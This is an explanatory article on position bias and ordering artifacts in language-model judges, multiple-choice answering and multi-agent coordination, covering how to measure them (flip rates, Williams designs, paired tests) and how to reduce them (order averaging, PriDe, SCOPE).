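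Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking function that every training run shares, and prove that this solves the problem as Hu and colleagues posed it. They then argue that this solution defeats the purpose, because developers who can agree on an arbitrary tie-breaking function could have agreed on lever 4 directly. They propose allowing developers to share only high-level ideas for a training method, not code, parameters or random seeds.

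### Building or training policies that strangers can match

Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, build the symmetry into the network. Their method relabels the input in several ways, runs the network on each version, undoes the relabelling in each output and averages the results:

S(ψ)(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ψ(gx)

Here ψ is the original network and the sum runs over all relabellings *g* in the set *G*. For example, the earlier repair agent, with weights of 1.0 and 0.8, scores the two machines 5.0 and 4.0 when both have a wear of 5. Swapping the machines leaves the input unchanged, so the scores are again 5.0 and 4.0, and undoing the swap makes them 4.0 and 5.0. Averaging the two sets of scores gives both machines 4.5, which removes the accidental preference.

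The experiments used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to give each other hints. A perfect score is 25. The five colours are interchangeable, which gives 120 possible relabellings, and the method used 5 or 10 of them. When paired with separately trained partners, Other-Play agents averaged 15.3 points, and the equivariant agents averaged 15.5 with 5 relabellings and 16.1 with 10. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the averages. The share of games that scored zero fell more clearly, from 31% with Other-Play to 24% with 5 relabellings and 20% with 10.

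Symmetry alone does not make a good partner. As Muglich and colleagues point out, a policy that acts completely at random is also equivariant.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, got much better results by changing one setting of a standard training method, the strength of its entropy bonus. This bonus rewards the agent for keeping the probabilities of different actions spread out. If it is strong enough, it stops a slight preference for one convention from reinforcing itself. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action. The table gives average Hanabi scores for a weak and a strong bonus.

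| Players | Entropy setting | With training partners | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |

With the weak bonus, four agents from different runs scored almost nothing together, although each did very well with its training partners. Testing agents only with their training partners would have made the weak bonus look better.

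Forkel and colleagues also prove that, when the bonus is large enough, training leads to the same equivariant policy from any starting point. The proof assumes that the policy stores a separate number for every action in every situation, and that training follows the exact gradient (the direction of steepest improvement). An earlier version of the paper extended the result to the noisy steps of real training. The researchers withdrew the extension after finding a mistake in its proof, but they still expect the extended result to be true.

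A policy can respect every symmetry and still be a poor one. In their counterexample, two players each choose one of three options. They earn 3 if both choose the first or both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and nothing if they differ. With a very strong bonus, each player chooses almost at random during training. Against such a partner, the options earn about 1, 1 and 0.67 on average, so the agent learns to rank the first two above the third.

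When the agent then drops the randomness, the first two options are still tied, so it picks each half the time. Two such agents match half the time and earn 1.5 on average. They would have earned 2 if both had chosen the third option, which is as easy to identify as the 0.9 lever. This problem did not arise in Hanabi, but in a newer game called Yokai, the agents became compatible with strangers only when the bonus was so strong that they could no longer learn to play well.

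### Language models that call a convention natural

Language-model agents can also use words to coordinate. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (November 2026), Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested whether this helps. In one of their games, the first player sees a cat or a dog and the second has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can signal for free by turning a light on or leaving it off, or can pay 5 to remove the wall between them so that the second player can see the animal.

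The players earn 10 if they agree on whether "on" means cat or dog, and lose 10 if they disagree. When the partner is equally likely to follow either convention, signalling earns 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5.

The prompt told the models to aim for good results with independently developed partners, yet many signalled. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that nothing favoured either convention, then chose "on" for cat as the usual one. GPT-5.2, the second player, reasoned that "on" naturally meant dog.

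Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical model did not help. It removed the wall in about 75% of trials under the ordinary prompt, but in only about 5% when told this. In the other trials it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal conveyed nothing.

More reasoning had mixed effects, as it did with position bias. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low reasoning effort but did so in 74% of trials at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's share rose only from 6% to 11%. GPT-5 mini's average reward fell from 3.2 to 0.9 because longer reasoning made it more likely to assume a shared convention that did not exist.

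Labels did help when they led every model to the same convention. In another game with two equally good conventions, five models wrote programs to play for them. Programs by different models averaged 9.5 out of 10 when paired, because most matched the options in alphabetical order. A method that ignores labels would have taken the safe option, worth 8. The advantage is fragile because alphabetical order depends on the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Katze" (cat) comes after "Hund" (dog) in German.

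Hayler and colleagues then used a short set of shared principles to instruct the models to avoid any action that relied on a convention or a division of roles that could be swapped for an equivalent one. In the cat-and-dog game, all 16 pairings of four recent models then earned exactly 5 in every game, although each pairing played only five games.

The same principles lowered scores in games where players benefited from forming a convention. In a ten-round version of the game, players could reveal the answer once, agree on a signal through experience and then earn up to 10 points per round. Without the principles, GPT-5.2 averaged 83 points in total and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96. With them, both took the safe option in every round and earned 50. The principles also reduced the programs' average from 9.5 to 7.1 in the game where alphabetical order had helped.

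### When an arbitrary choice is harmless, useful or harmful

An arbitrary choice is harmless when the items are equal and the system takes the result into account next time, as when it chooses between pumps whose wear it can observe. It can also be harmless when the result isn't recorded, if the choice occurs only once and nobody has a stake in which item is chosen. Real machines are never identical, so in practice the difference between them only has to be too small to matter.

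Breaking a tie arbitrarily is useful when failing to choose is worse than either choice. Hayler and colleagues describe a video of two driverless Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first. If both follow the same rule and neither uses chance, they can wait forever. If each tosses a coin to decide whether to go or wait, they make different choices half the time, so one gets through after two attempts on average. A convention such as "the car heading north goes first" works at once if both cars have it. Driving on the left is just as arbitrary, and it is safe because all drivers in the country follow the same rule.

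A tie causes harm when it is false, when the same party keeps losing, or when a partner breaks it differently. A false tie, like the one between the two bearings with 10% of their life left, needs better inputs, because a fairer draw would still send the crew to the wrong bearing half the time. A supplier who loses every tie needs rotation or a random draw. Two agents that must match need a shared convention or an option they can both identify without one, and separate random draws would make their problem worse.

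## How can an ordering artifact be detected and measured?

To detect an ordering artifact, a tester asks the same question in different orders and checks whether the choice follows the item or its place. This procedure works for any model that picks one of several options:

1. Fix the model version, the settings and every word of the prompt except the order and labels of the items.
2. Prepare three kinds of comparison: identical items, items of nearly equal merit, and items with a clear winner.
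3. Show every item equally often in every place. With two items, use both orders. With more, include reversed orders as well as rotations.
4. Change the labels separately from the order.
5. Ask some questions several times in exactly the same order, to see how often the answer changes by chance.
6. Translate each answer back into the item it stands for, and record both the item and its place.
7. Calculate the results for each comparison before pooling them.

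Questions with options such as "all of the above" do not belong in such a test, because these options change meaning or stop making sense when they move. Hanna and Feng found 78 such questions among their 1,140 from MMLU. In 37 of the 41 where such an option was correct, it was option D. When GPT-4.1 mini was shown one option at a time, so that position could have no effect, its accuracy still looked low on questions whose right answer was D. Removing the 78 questions raised that accuracy from 77.4% to 82.6%. A difference in accuracy between letters in a single ordering can therefore come from the questions themselves.

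### Identical items, neutral labels and reversed orders

Identical options give the clearest evidence of an ordering artifact, because merit cannot explain the choice between them. *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) examines Laya, a model that scores all the options in one pass instead of writing an answer. Laya's developers report in a note in their code that the scores of five identical options spread by 3.59 on the log-odds scale.

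Buchanan and Foster paired each of 170 portfolios with an exact copy of itself and calculated

R = 1 − |P_A − P_B| / (P_A + P_B)

where *P_A* and *P_B* are the probabilities of the two labels. *R* is 1 if the labels are equally likely and 0 if one gets all the probability. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.84, which corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42. GPT-4o averaged 0.009, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.000. Yet all twelve models, with position averaged out, ranked the better portfolio higher whenever it had both a higher return and a lower risk. A test made up only of clear winners would have missed the effect.

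A test with only identical items cannot measure how large a difference in merit an item's position can override. Qwen3-8B's *R* of 0.014 corresponds to a position term of about 5 on the log-odds scale, but the term was only 0.30 in the experiment where the model chose at once between different portfolios. The test therefore also needs items that are nearly equal in merit.

Labels with no natural sequence help to separate the effect of position from the effect of the label. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose the best of several images labelled with letters. When the researchers replaced the letters with two-character codes unrelated to the order, the model still picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% for an even spread, so the letter "A" was not the cause. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) changes the labels and keeps the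 order. A model first rates texts on a scale where 1 means "very negative". The scale is then reversed in both the instructions and the worked examples, so that 1 means "very positive".

With three or more items, testing only rotations of one order can miss an effect, because rotation puts each item in every position but never changes the items' cyclic order. Suppose a model picks A in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, but B in CBA, BAC and ACB. The first three orders are rotations of one another, so a test that uses only those finds no flips.

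A Williams design avoids this without extra calls when the number of items is even. For four items, the orders are ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each item appears once in each position and once directly after each of the others, and the set also contains the reverse of every order. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, compared rotations with Williams designs on seven models, using questions with six options. Rotations captured 86 to 95% of the variation that order causes in a model's probabilities, and Williams designs captured 91 to 98%.

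### What the measures can tell apart

The table defines four common measures and gives their expected values for three simple ways of choosing. The first three rows assume two options. The last row compares two rankings of a longer list, one made before the list is reversed and one made after.

| Measure | Formula | By content | By order | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-slot rate | choices of the first item / all choices | 50% | 100% | 50% |
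| Flip rate | comparisons in which the chosen item changes / all comparisons | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Position gap, Δ | highest accuracy − lowest accuracy, by place of the right answer | 0 | 100 points | 0 |
| Rank correlation, τ | (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A model that chooses by content can have the same first-slot rate and position gap as one that guesses, but their flip rates differ. A flip rate of 50%, however, could come from pure guessing or from a model that decides half its comparisons by position. A report of an order effect should therefore include both the flip rate and the first-slot rate.

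With more than two options, studies calculate the flip rate in different ways. *Bits or permutations?* compares pairs of orders and finds that the small model Qwen3-0.6B chooses a different option in 42% of them. Another method counts the answers that change at least once over several orders, which gives 77% for the same model over eight orders. Random guessing among four options would give a flip rate of 75% by the first method. By the second, it would give 98% with just four orders, because four random guesses all match only 1 time in 64.

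The same paper gives an example of a pure preference for one position. The question was which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. Qwen3-0.6B chose the flashlights and batteries in all four rotations of the options. A compressed version of the model answered "A" each time, so it chose four different options and was right once.

To find out which places a model favours, *BayesBench* (2026) calculates an offset for each place ℓ:

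δ_ℓ = average probability given to place ℓ − 1/K

Here *K* is the number of options, and the average covers all rotations. If a model gives the first of five places an average probability of 0.29, its offset is 0.29 − 1/5 = 0.09. The paper proves that averaging over the rotations removes these offsets if each place adds or subtracts a fixed amount of probability. That condition can hold only for small offsets, since an option with a probability of 0.95 cannot gain another 0.09.

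A model without position bias can still be affected by order, as *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) points out. The two factors that Ok and colleagues measure over a full set of rotations show how:

spread of choices over places = flip rate × skew

The spread is the standard deviation, across places, of each place's share of all choices. The skew is the same measure calculated only on the questions whose answer changes. A model with a flip rate of 60% and a skew of 0.05 has a spread of 0.03, and so does a model with a flip rate of 10% and a skew of 0.30. The first model changes its answer on most questions, while the second changes few answers but strongly favours certain places when it does.

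When Hanna and Feng asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, its flip rate barely changed, from 55% to 53%, even though the standard deviation of its accuracy over the four places fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points. The standard deviation alone would have suggested that reasoning had fixed the problem.

### A worked example

Suppose a model chooses X over Y in 70% of trials when X comes first and 40% when X comes second. With equally many trials in each order, X's share of the choices is

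(70 + 40) / 2 = 55%

When X comes second, Y comes first and wins the other 60%. The first-slot rate is therefore

(70 + 60) / 2 = 65%

A choice model like the one in *DIAL* separates the two influences into a content term *c*, which favours X if positive, and a position term *p*, which favours whichever item comes first:

log-odds of X when first = c + p = ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

log-odds of X when second = c − p = ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41

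Half the sum of the two values gives *c* = 0.22, and half the difference gives *p* = 0.63. Without the position term, the model would choose X about 55% of the time. Between two equally good items, it would choose the first about 65% of the time. Because *p* is larger than *c*, the model is more likely to choose whichever item comes first.

These percentages do not determine the flip rate. If they describe random choices about a single pair, the chance that one trial in each order gives different winners is

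0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%

But two trials in the same order would also disagree 42% of the time with X first and 48% with X second, or 45% on average, so changing the order adds only 9 of the 54 percentage points. The procedure therefore repeats some questions unchanged, a check that Shi and colleagues call repetition stability.

The same percentages could also come from 100 different comparisons between an answer from system X and one from system Y, judged by a model that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. Suppose the judge prefers X in either order in 40 comparisons, prefers Y in either order in 30, and picks whichever answer comes first in the other 30. X still wins 70% of the comparisons when first and 40% when second, but the flip rate is 30% and order causes every flip. A tester can tell these two cases apart only by recording the result of every comparison in both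 orders.

At temperature zero, the tester needs the model's probabilities or many different comparisons, because repeating the same comparison adds almost no information and does not reveal fragile preferences.

### What counterbalancing hides

Counterbalancing prevents position from favouring one item in the pooled result, but it does not remove position from the individual choices. A model that always takes the first item gives every item a score of 50%, however good or bad the items are. If it decides a share *d* of comparisons by position and chooses X in a share *c* of the rest, the pooled result for X is

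measured share = (1 − d) × c + d / 2

Two sets of items can therefore appear to differ in appeal when they differ only in *d*.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, October 2026) found an ordering artifact in research on "AI-AI bias", the tendency of language models to prefer text written by language models. In the original study, Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films, in both orders. Żatuchin used the published counts to test whether each model also prefers its own writing to that of other models.

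Position effects can make a model seem to disfavor its own text. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human-written ones 63% of the time, about 20 percentage points less often than it chose other models' descriptions. But position decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own descriptions, against 26% of those involving other models'. In the comparisons where it chose the same text in both orders, its own descriptions did about 2 points better than other models'.

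The formula reproduces this result. It gives a *c* of about 95% both when *d* is 0.72 and the measured share is 63%, and when *d* is 0.26 and the measured share is 83%. The model's preference was almost the same in both cases, but position hid most of it in the first.

Mixtral 8x22B showed the opposite pattern, as its apparent 12-point preference for its own product descriptions almost vanished when Żatuchin removed the comparisons decided by position. Across the four sets of results that allowed this check, models decided about the same share of comparisons by position for their own texts (42%) as for others' (41%). The original finding that models prefer model-written text still stands.

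Removing comparisons in this way keeps mainly those with a large difference in appeal, so the remaining preferences look stronger than those over all items. The method also counts some guesses as decisions by position, because a model that guesses picks the same position twice in half of its comparisons. The first-slot rate helps distinguish guessing from a consistent preference for one position, because guessing leaves the rate near 50%. In the 27 runs that Żatuchin examined, it ranged from 11% to 92%.

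Averaging can also distort comparisons between groups of items. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals one after another, in 200 shuffled lists. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. An item's result thus depended on its neighbours as well as its place. Their simplest model for such a judge is

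log-odds of accepting = quality + β × (1 if it accepted the previous item) + γ × (1 if first) + u

where *u* is how lenient the judge is on that list. Li and Ding show that shuffling and averaging will identify the best item, given enough lists and a clear enough lead. It can fail to measure the difference in quality between two groups, because acceptance rates do not rise in a straight line with the log-odds.

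For example, suppose two proposals in one group have qualities of 0 and 4, and both proposals in another have a quality of 2. Both groups average 2, but even with no order effects the judge would accept 74% of the first group and 88% of the second. More data would make the estimate of this misleading difference more precise but wouldn't remove it. Li and Ding therefore recommend fitting the choice model to the individual ratings. Someone who wants only the acceptance rates can still use the averages.

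### When correct answers hide the effect

A model that answers almost every question correctly has almost no answers left for order to change. Ok and colleagues express this as a limit on the flip rate, where *A* is the accuracy averaged over all *K* rotations:

flip rate ≤ K × (1 − A)

The limit follows because if the model's answer to a question changes across its *K* rotations, at least one of those answers must be wrong. With four options and 98% accuracy, the answer can change on at most 8% of questions, even if the model always takes the first option when it is unsure. In Ku's law school test, GPT-5 got nearly 99% right in each order, so order could have changed the result on at most about 25 of the 1,037 questions.

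*Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) reports that position bias is detectable only at accuracies of about 60% to 95%. The July 2026 study gave four commercial models questions from five MMLU subjects, with the options in every possible order. All the leading models score above that range on standard MMLU, so Tamba concludes that a missing signal there means "not measurable, not unbiased". A June 2026 paper that Tamba cites had also described this ceiling effect.

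The upper limit of 95% depends on the size of the test. Four options have 24 orders, so Tamba's 24,000 calls amount to about 50 questions for each model and subject. At 98% accuracy, a model makes only about one question's worth of errors. A test with thousands of questions could detect a bias at higher accuracy, but it would still measure the bias only on the few questions the model finds difficult.

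Order also has the largest effect on those questions. Khan and L divided 951 questions into three groups by Laya's confidence. Reordering changed 54% of the answers in the least confident group, 16% in the middle group and 8% in the most confident. A test can avoid the ceiling effect by using harder questions, near-equal items, identical items, or random-word questions like those of Nowak and colleagues, which no model can answer from knowledge.

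### Sample size and paired tests

Each comparison appears in both orders, so its two results should be analysed as a pair. If the same item wins in both orders, the model has chosen each place once, which gives no information about which place it favours. That information comes only from comparisons in which the winner changes with the order. A paired test counts how often the model chose the first place both times and how often it chose the second place both times. If the model favours neither place, the two counts should differ only as much as heads and tails do in tosses of a fair coin.

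The pairwiseLLM software guide *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* recommends this test and warns against an older one that treats every answer as independent. In its archived results, 15 combinations of model and settings judged 190 pairs of writing samples in both orders. The guide no longer includes the individual judgements, but the published percentages determine the counts if every answer was valid. The table compares the two tests for three models without extended thinking. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as uneven as the one observed if the model favours neither place.

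| Model | First place both times | Second place both times | Older test, p | Paired test, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 2 | 19 | 0.09 | 0.0002 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 9 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The older test finds no clear bias in any of the models, because the many consistent pairs dilute the reversals. The paired test finds strong evidence that Kimi-K2 favours the second position. The paired test still slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, because each writing sample appears in 19 pairs and the pairs are not fully independent.

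A high p-value does not establish that a model is unbiased. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 20 reversals are compatible with a true rate of first-place reversals between 32% and 77%. The test needs at least six reversals, all in the same direction, to produce a p-value below 0.05. A model with a flip rate of 6% therefore needs about 100 comparisons before the test can detect even a completely one-sided preference.

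An interval shows this uncertainty better than a conclusion alone. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds a term for answer position to a choice model of judges' verdicts on chatbot answers. It estimates the term at −0.165 and concludes that judges favour the second answer, but the 95% interval runs from −0.253 to +0.076, which includes no effect and a small preference for the first.

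In the worked example, 100 trials in each order would give a position term of 0.63 ± 0.29 and a content term of 0.22 ± 0.29. The tester could be confident that the model favours the first position, but not that it prefers X. To have an 80% chance of detecting the preference for X, the tester would need about 350 trials in each order.

Running more trials on the same few items or models helps less than adding new ones. Żatuchin found that a standard analysis of individual trials gave very strong evidence that models prefer their own text (3.9 standard errors from zero). But the results for different pairings of writer and chooser varied about four times as much as random variation between trials would predict, and an exact test that treated each pairing as one observation gave a p-value of 0.14. Żatuchin estimated that a study of five models would have a 66% chance of detecting a 5-point preference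 with 200 trials per pairing and an 85% chance with 3,000. A study of eight models would have an 86% chance with 200 trials per pairing.

A bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty in a flip rate or position gap. It draws questions at random from the test, with replacement, recalculates the measure, and repeats this many times. Each drawn question must include all its orders, because treating them as separate questions would understate the uncertainty.

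Testing many models, subjects or prompts also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if order has no effect anywhere. Holm's correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest of *m* with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Among the 15 combinations in the writing test, Kimi-K2's result passes. GPT-5.1's p-value is the eighth smallest and fails because it is above 0.05/8, or about 0.006.

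Deciding in advance what will count as an effect prevents a similar problem. Khan and L set a minimum of 5 percentage points before calculating the results of their remedies. Yuan and Yuan fixed eight pass-or-fail criteria beforehand and report that five failed.

### The matching test for control policies

For a policy with numbered inputs and outputs, the tester runs it on a recorded observation *X*, reorders the items and runs it again. Undoing the reordering in the second output puts each value back with its own item, and the two outputs should then match. Thakur and Singhal measure the difference as

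E = ‖P⁻¹ f(PX) − f(X)‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of outputs. For the repair agent with weights of 1.0 and 0.8, machines X and Y score 5.0 and 4.8 in one order and 4.0 and 6.0 in the other, so

E = (4.0 − 5.0)² + (6.0 − 4.8)² = 2.44

The agent also services a different machine. Thakur and Singhal count such action changes separately. Both measures are necessary because a large change in scores may leave the action the same, while a tiny one may change it when two actions have nearly equal scores.

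Exact ties can also make the two measures disagree. If both machines have a wear of 5 and a policy gives both a score of 5, *E* is zero. But if the software breaks ties by choosing the lowest-numbered machine, swapping their numbers changes which one the crew services. The tester should compare the final actions as well as the network's outputs, and include states with identical items.

When a test reorders the items in a policy's input, any memory the policy keeps about an item must move with that item's data. If the test runs for a whole episode, the tester must also return the actions to the original order before carrying them out. Otherwise one robot's command goes to another, and the test measures that mix-up instead of the policy's dependence on order.

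Results can differ greatly between training runs. In Thakur and Singhal's tests with three agents, *E* averaged 0.293 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.355. The share of changed actions varied less, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. To test whether the numbering affects training itself, the tester has to retrain the policy under several numberings, with several random starts for each.

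A team whose agents all act alike passes the matching test, so Thakur and Singhal also report the reward and the number of different actions divided by the number of agents. With three agents, this ratio is at least 0.33. It averaged 0.65 for their ordinary policy and 0.43 for the policy trained with a mild penalty on order dependence.

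## Can the effect be removed without retraining the model?

Asking a model the same question in several orders and averaging its answers removes much of the effect, but each extra order requires another call. Corrections that use less compute mostly balance how often the model picks each letter or position, and many individual answers still change with the order.

### Averaging over orders

The software shows the model the same K options in m different orders and notes the probability of each option, wherever it appears. The score of option *i* is

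score(i) = [P₁(i) + P₂(i) + … + P_m(i)] / m

where *P_j(i)* is its probability in order *j*. The option with the highest score wins. If the software can't see probabilities, it can count votes instead.

| Orders used | Calls, K = 4 | Calls, K = 10 | What can still affect the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All K! orders | 24 | 3,628,800 | Nothing about the order |
| K rotations | 4 | 10 | Which items tend to precede which |
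| Williams design | 4 | 10 | Some more complex order effects |
| m random orders | m | m | The luck of the draw |

Averaging a model's probabilities across different orderings of the options can reveal a preference that counting its votes does not. In the power-failure example from *Bits or permutations?*, the compressed model answered "A" in all four rotations, so each option got one vote. The correct answer, flashlights and batteries, had an average probability of 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the runner-up. Each option had benefited from the letter "A" once, so the averages showed the model's weak preference for the correct answer.

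On 1,200 questions, averaging over four rotations of the option list raised the accuracy of the uncompressed Qwen3-0.6B from 49.4% to 54.8%, and that of Qwen3-1.7B from 67.4% to 71.2%. But reversing the list before rotating it still changed the averaged answer on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one.

This happens because rotations never change the options' cyclic order, which is also why they are an incomplete test. A Williams design avoids the problem by including the reverse of every order. It needs no more calls than rotation if the number of options is even, but twice as many if it is odd.

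Yuan and Yuan prove that averaging over a set of orders leaves behind exactly the variation that a test using the same orders misses. Anyone who averages over rotations should therefore check the result with other orders.

When using random orders, the user can choose how many to run and therefore how much compute to use. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, using a small model that, like Jev, returns a probability for each option. They measured the difference between the model's average accuracy over different orders and the share of questions it got right in every order tested. Across seven datasets, this difference was 10.4 points with one random order, 7.0 with two, 5.0 with four and 3.5 with eight.

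Long lists make averaging slower and less effective. With 151 options, the median response time rose from 41 milliseconds for one order to 4.8 seconds for all the rotations. On another dataset, averaging over eight random orders left a drop of 0.1 points with 4 options and 2.8 points with 60.

### What averaging leaves behind

A more stable answer can still be wrong. Ok and colleagues tested a two-call version that multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order. It stabilised the answers to about a third of the questions whose answers had changed. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions that models answered with the same wrong option in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. In about nine of ten of these new consistently wrong cases, the models settled on the option they had already chosen most often.

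Using an order and its reverse also cancels only some position preferences. Reversing four options moves the first to fourth place and the second to third. If a model's preference declines steadily from "A" to "D", each option gains in one order what it loses in the other. But if the model favours both ends of the list, the first and last options benefit in both orders.

When software counts votes from both orders, a strong position bias can completely hide a weak preference. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined judges that compared summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of them it chose the later summary both times. This gives each summary one vote, so the result is a tie even if the model slightly preferred one of them.

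Knowing the model's choice probabilities can make it possible to recover such a preference. In the earlier example based on the choice model of Cai and colleagues, averaging the percentages shrank a preference of 62% to 52%, but averaging the log-odds gives 62% again. This works if position has an equally strong effect in both orders and the probabilities are known accurately. If the position bias in that example were 8 instead of 3, the better item would win 99.98% of the time when first and 0.06% when second, so a few hundred votes would look the same as if the model had no preference.

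Asking a question repeatedly in the same order averages out random variation but does not correct a systematic bias, as Padolsey notes in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Asking once in each order may cancel the position effects, but at temperatures above zero each answer still depends partly on chance.

### Dividing out the preference for a letter

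*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* introduced PriDe, which needs little more than one call per question. It assumes that the probability of a letter combines the model's prior for that letter with its judgement of the option behind it:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × content(option)

The tester first asks a small sample of the questions, typically 5%, in all K rotations. Each option appears behind each letter once, so the content adds the same amount to every letter's average log-probability. Any remaining difference between the letters comes from the prior:

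prior(letter) ∝ exp(average of log P(letter) over the rotations)

The tester averages the priors from the sample and uses the result to correct every other question:

corrected P(option) ∝ P(letter) / prior(letter)

Here is an invented case with four letters.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior from the sample | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Model's probability on a new question | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
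| Probability divided by prior | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.75 | 0.67 |
| Corrected probability | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

The model would answer "A", but the probability of 0.40 it gives "A" is typical for that letter. It gives "C" a much higher probability than usual, so the corrected answer is "C".

With a 5% sample, PriDe averages 1.15 calls per question for four options and 1.45 for ten. Across 20 older models answering science questions, it reduced the imbalance between letters (the standard deviation of accuracy across them) by an average of 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Averaging four rotations of the options on every question reduced the imbalance by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7 points. PriDe therefore achieved about two-thirds of the improvement in balance but less than a quarter of the gain in accuracy.

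PriDe relies on the prior being similar from one question to the next. In the original tests, a prior estimated on one subject also reduced the imbalance on others, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different. The correction can also add bias to a model that had little, as it did on the science questions, where Llama 2 70B's imbalance rose from 2.3 to 5.2 points.

In Ok and colleagues' 2026 comparisons, moving all the right answers from one letter to another changed accuracy by up to 16.7 points on average. PriDe reduced this range to 9.6 points, the two-order method reduced it to 8.2, and using PriDe before combining two orders reduced it to 5.3. However, PriDe alone left the share of questions with changing answers almost the same.

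In Liu and colleagues' comparison, PriDe increased the drop in accuracy from 10.4 to 12.5 points. Most of the increase came from three small datasets with 60 to 151 options, where a 5% sample contained only 10 to 15 questions. The drop changed little on the other four datasets. They conclude that the remaining order effects mostly differed from question to question, and that a single shared correction cannot fix such differences. Their model had also trained on data with the right answers spread evenly across positions, so it may have had little shared preference for PriDe to remove.

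Yuan and Yuan compared PriDe with averaging on newer models, using six-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The last two columns give the percentage of cases in which two different starting orders still led to different answers after averaging.

| Model | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, PriDe | Accuracy, six rotations | Accuracy, Williams design | Changed answers, rotations | Changed answers, Williams |
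|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.0 | 63.6 | 68.9 | 69.6 | 14.2 | 9.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69.8 | 70.8 | 75.6 | 76.5 | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.9 | 42.4 | 47.6 | 49.6 | 28.1 | 20.2 |

The Williams design made answers more stable than rotations did in all seven models tested. Its advantage in accuracy was not statistically reliable for any single model.

### Placing the right answer against the bias

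*SCOPE* changes the test instead of the model's answers. The tester sends the model 1,000 empty prompts, which ask it to choose among random letters, and records how often it picks each position. If it picks position *i* with probability *p_i*, the tester puts the right answer there with probability

q_i = (1/p_i) / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p_n)

A model that picks the four positions 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the time will find the right answer there 12, 16, 24 and 48% of the time. Guessing by position then succeeds in

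0.40 × 0.12 + 0.30 × 0.16 + 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.10 × 0.48 = 19.2%

of cases. The paper proves that this rate can never exceed 1/n, or 25% with four options. The method also hides the labels and tends to place the most similar wrong option far from the right answer.

This stops a model from gaining marks through a favoured position, but an ordinary random shuffle already limits the expected success rate of such guesses to 25%. SCOPE lowers that rate further for biased models, which makes scores harder to compare. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MMLU, the calculated rate was 0.4%. If that model could answer 60 of 100 questions and guessed the rest by position, its expected score under SCOPE would be 60.2, compared with 70 for an equally capable model without position bias.

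SCOPE made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more consistent on 500 commonsense questions, each asked five times. The number it got right every time rose from 337 to 398, but the number it got wrong every time also rose, from 34 to 59.

A test that places the right answer in a chosen position cannot help with a live decision, because the tester must already know the answer. An employer who knew which applicant was best would not need the model. The test's estimate of the bias could still be used in a correction like PriDe's, but Ok and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates from prompts without content did harm.

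### Telling the model to ignore the order

An instruction is easy to add, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling judges that order should not influence them. The evidence that this works is poor. Padolsey pooled results from several early-2025 models and found that asking them to "avoid any position biases" increased the preference for the second option by over 5 percentage points when the labels were "(A)" and "(B)". The same instruction had different effects with other labels. In one set-up where choices had been more balanced, it reduced the share going to "A" to 26.6%.

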